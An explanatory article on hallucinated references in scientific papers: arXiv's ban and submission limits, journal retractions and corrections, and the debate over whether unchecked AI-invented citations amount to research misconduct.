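The conference ICLR rejected every 2026 submission in which its chairs confirmed a hallucinated reference. Some leading journals told the news site STAT that they rely on software to stop such papers early, according to 李 and 梅 (2026) in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault?"), an article for a Chinese science outlet. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA said they had tools for verifying references. The Science journals said they already used automated checks and had found no fake references in their published papers. That is reassuring only if they also searched their older papers, which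 they didn't make clear.

### arXiv's one-year ban

The preprint server arXiv rejects submissions containing "incontrovertible evidence" that their authors did not check what a language model wrote, such as hallucinated references or leftover chatbot remarks. It also bans the authors for a year, after which they can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted. Dietterich (2026), who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced the penalty on X on 14 May.

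The second part of the penalty is severe because researchers use arXiv mostly to share work before peer review. Dietterich gave no end date for this restriction. Two months later, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). A suspended author can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only "in a number of cases", depending on the offence. This requirement typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers. It isn't clear whether arXiv softened the penalty or Dietterich's short posts left out the details.

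The ban enforces the old principle that everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had punished breaches of its code of conduct before, but until recently had no standard sanction for careless use of AI. He wanted to publicise the sanction as a deterrent, and said that moderators would consider appeals. Tay notes that the announcement appeared on social media rather than on a formal page of arXiv's website, but thinks researchers should take it seriously because Dietterich also explained it to Nature.

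arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be on the paper. In a collaboration of thousands, it would not suspend everyone. It would leave the collaboration to find and discipline the member who posted the paper, and might suspend that person too. Sigurðsson said there had been several cases of people posting without their collaboration's clearance, and even of outsiders adding a collaboration's name without telling it.

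An invented reference is strong evidence that no author looked it up, but weaker evidence that a language model wrote it. Authors copied the wrong AugMix title from a website, and a moderator who searched only for an exact title match could have mistaken it for a hallucination, which is why appeals matter.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts praised the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. A rough calculation supports their doubt. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the share of arXiv papers with an unmatched reference rose by at least 2 percentage points. At 30,000 papers a month, 2% would mean 600 offending papers, most with several authors.

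arXiv is also unlikely to notice many of them. Dietterich said that it uses a standard detector of AI-written text to choose papers for closer scrutiny, and readers can file complaints about papers already online. A researcher who writes every sentence but takes the references from a chatbot could easily pass the detector. Someone whose own prose happens to resemble a chatbot's will get more scrutiny. Dietterich accepted that the process could be biased and invited researchers to study it.

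Natalie Khalil, who runs an AI peer-review company, told Nature that banned researchers will publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to accept their work. The psychologist Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, said he had informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the low-quality AI material. If that is also true of invented references, relatively few bans could remove many of them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

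arXiv has since limited how much anyone can submit. From 1 October 2026, each author may submit at most two new papers a month, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet relaying a report in Nature. Authors posted about 40,000 papers in September, up from about 30,000 a month between March and July, and Sigurðsson attributed the surge mainly to AI "slop". As Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media, arXiv said that submissions had doubled in two years. The limit does not target bad references, though it may give the nearly 300 volunteer moderators more time for each paper. Co-authors can get round it by taking turns to submit, as the physicist Victor Galitski pointed out.

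澎湃新闻 also says that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references. This may loosely describe the policy announcement, since the article gives no number. arXiv is testing language models to help with moderation, but Dietterich says they are far from ready for use.

### From correction to retraction

Journals have reacted to invented references in published work in very different ways, as the table shows.

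| Publication | Invented or untraceable references | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dental paper citing Cabanac | One, based on a real preprint | Corrected two months after a report on PubPeer |
| Study in PLOS ONE | 18 of 76 | Retracted |
| Springer Nature book on machine learning | 25 of 46 | Retracted |
| Springer Nature article on bowel surgery | 12 of 14 | Retracted |
| Commentary in PNAS | Most of a dozen or so | Retracted after nine months |
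| Editorial in the Journal of Further and Higher Education | Several | Retracted after six months |
| Paper in DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences | Five | Not updated after a year |

Resnik and Hosseini (2026) give the PLOS ONE figures in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, and Tay describes the two Springer Nature retractions. The publisher said it was no longer confident that the machine-learning book was reliable.

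PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted its commentary on 6 July 2026. According to 李 and 梅's account of the retraction notice, the two authors used Microsoft Copilot to convert a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and didn't check the results. Looking up each number in PubMed would have returned the right record, but without that lookup, a language model's output is a guess.

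On that account, the authors started with real papers and lost them during formatting, which is close to the honest error that some researchers want journals to treat leniently. PNAS still retracted the commentary, but the authors had also broken the journal's rules by using AI to make a figure, so it's unclear whether PNAS would have retracted it for the references alone.

In November, Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom by the two editors of the Journal of Further and Higher Education and their deputy. The reference list contained nonexistent articles, wrong journals and wrong authors. The publisher was already investigating in September, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026). Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports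 that the publisher asked the three for details to verify the references, and that they could not explain the errors.

The DARU paper credited Ivan Oransky of Retraction Watch with an article he never wrote. PubPeer commenters soon found five references that did not seem to exist and three more with wrong DOIs or links. A year later, the journal had not updated the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). Under its stated policy, Springer Nature would have rejected the same paper as a submission. Authors deserve a fair hearing, which takes time, but anyone can check in an afternoon whether five articles exist. The journal could have published an expression of concern to warn readers in the meantime.

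In December 2025, a Springer Nature journal retracted a two-month-old article on fertility in Hong Kong because AI had invented some of its references. The corresponding author, a University of Hong Kong professor, had asked for the retraction. He gave up his post as an associate dean, and the first author, a doctoral student, faced disciplinary proceedings. In May 2026, the Journal of Medical Ethics retracted a paper whose only author was an American high-school student. The student had used AI to find and understand sources without verifying them. The journal also reported evidence of manipulated peer review but declined to give details.

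Scholars who get false credit rarely hear about it, but after Disability Studies Quarterly retracted an article, its editor wrote to apologise to all six scholars the article had falsely cited. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) quotes one of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, who suspects that most hallucinated citations "are never discovered".

Many invented references are discovered only because a reader happens to look them up. Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026) describes an ecologist who wanted to read a study on rewilding cited in a 2024 book and could find no record of it. She asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation from the chapter's authors.

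### How often publishers act

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers when Topaz and colleagues did their Lancet audit in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, so about 45 had received a correction, retraction or other notice.

The figure shows that publishers were not finding and fixing these papers by themselves. It does not show that they refused to act on the rest, since some of the papers were only days or weeks old, and in many cases probably nobody had reported the fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to screen what they have already published, and to correct or retract papers whose conclusions are compromised.

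All five publishers promised in April to investigate the publications that Nature and Grounded AI flagged, but by early December none seemed to have announced a result. Journals may well have issued corrections or retractions without mentioning the audit, but outsiders can't easily check because Nature did not publish the list of flagged publications.

### Misconduct or mistake?

Guillaume Cabanac told Nature that a paper with hallucinated citations does not belong in the literature and compared it to a plane flying with "inexistent bolts". He wants publishers to promptly issue an expression of concern, then decide whether to correct or retract the paper. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, go further in a commentary published with the Lancet audit. They argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are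 responsible for the whole text and retractions would make other authors more careful.

Resnik and Hosseini ask when an invented reference would count as research misconduct under US federal rules. These rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exempt honest error. To find misconduct, an institution must show that the act departed significantly from accepted practice, that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the evidence makes the charge more likely true than not.

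Resnik and Hosseini rule out plagiarism, because an invented reference takes nothing from a real work, and falsification, because the model makes up a citation instead of altering one. That leaves fabrication, which means making up data or results. A US government definition of data is the factual material needed to validate research findings. Most references only give background or credit, so they are not data in this sense. But in a review or a study of publication patterns, the cited papers can be the data. In Resnik and Hosseini's hypothetical example, a systematic review finds a drug reaction in five of 100 articles, but a language model invented all five, so the reviewer has reported made-up data.

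The US Public Health Service defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Resnik and Hosseini argue that language models are now so well known to invent references that using their output without checking it is reckless by this definition.

The argument is convincing for the studies that a systematic review counts, but less so for reviews in general. A review may cite many papers only as background, and those references are not data by Resnik and Hosseini's own test. The similar European definition they quote in support explicitly excludes scientific publications from research data. Recklessness also requires a known risk, and a researcher who asks a chatbot to tidy a finished reference list may not realise that it can replace the entries. Resnik and Hosseini say that only a few misconduct findings have ever rested on recklessness alone,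 so universities would have little precedent to follow.

Resnik and Hosseini answer two other objections. They concede that the people who wrote the federal definition in 2000 probably never thought of invented references, but say that old rules have to cover new technology. They also deny that universities would be overwhelmed with cases, because they don't propose searching past papers and most invented references are not data. They say penalties should depend on the nature, degree and frequency of the offence.

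Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, does not treat every fabricated reference as misconduct. She told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that institutions, not journals, have to judge it. Under US rules, recklessness can take the place of intent, so an author who never meant to deceive anyone could still be guilty of misconduct.

A journal doesn't need a finding of misconduct to retract a paper. The PNAS commentary probably doesn't meet Resnik and Hosseini's test for misconduct, because its references were not data, but the journal could still decide that readers should not rely on it. Hosseini told Nature that a journal must publish a correction even when an invented reference doesn't affect the findings and the authors disclosed their use of AI.

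### The harm and the sanction

People disagree about penalties largely because they see the harm differently. Resnik and Topaz are mainly concerned with whether the paper's conclusions still stand. Resnik told Retraction Watch that retraction should depend on the role of the citation. Topaz thinks correction is more proportionate when one or two incidental references are false, and believes that many of these are honest mistakes by authors who didn't verify what an AI tool gave them. By this standard, the dental paper needed only a correction, while the paper in the Lancet audit with 18 fabricated references out of 30 should be retracted.

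The same standard has harsher consequences for reviews. Topaz and colleagues write that readers and policymakers cannot evaluate the evidence when a reference does not lead to a real source, and doctors often base treatment guidelines on reviews. Tay describes how the damage can spread further when a researcher cites a paper that looks sound. By the time the journal retracts that paper over its invented references, the claim has entered other papers.

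Bauchner, Rivara and Dietterich put more weight on what an invented reference reveals about the paper's authors. If they didn't check whether a source exists, Dietterich asks, "what else are they not checking for?" To these critics, the purpose of the reference hardly matters. Chris Graf of Springer Nature partly agrees, because he sees broader problems behind most invented references, but the company still corrects a paper if its authors can explain the error and the rest of the paper is sound.

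Some evidence supports treating invented references as a warning sign. In Zhao and colleagues' data, they were five to six times as common in manuscripts that arXiv rejected as in those it accepted. That comparison doesn't show how often an otherwise respectable paper with one invented reference has other serious faults. Someone could find out by checking the data and quotations in a sample of such papers and in similar papers with clean reference lists. If the papers with invented references were much worse, the case for retracting them all would be far stronger.

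Invented references also harm people who had nothing to do with the paper. Other researchers waste time looking for work that doesn't exist, and Resnik and Hosseini warn that this can lead them into unproductive research. Real scholars are credited with claims they never made, or lose citations they earned. *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT* describes an old case, "Dr. O. Uplavici", who never existed. Somebody mistook a Czech title meaning "On dysentery" for an author's name, later writers copied the error, and a standard medical catalogue added the "Dr." The mistake did little damage then, but careers now depend on citation counts. Because of this harm, a correction is due even when the reference was minor, and telling the people falsely cited would help more than punishing the author.

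The choice of sanction also affects how much work journals face. If Nature's estimate is right, retracting every affected paper would mean more than 110,000 retractions for 2025 alone. If journals retracted only papers with three or more invented references, and these made up 9% of affected papers, as in the Lancet audit, the number would be about 10,000, but the rest would still need corrections. Resnik and Hosseini call issuing so many notices a logistical nightmare and suspect that this helps explain "stealth corrections", in which a journal changes a published paper without telling anyone.
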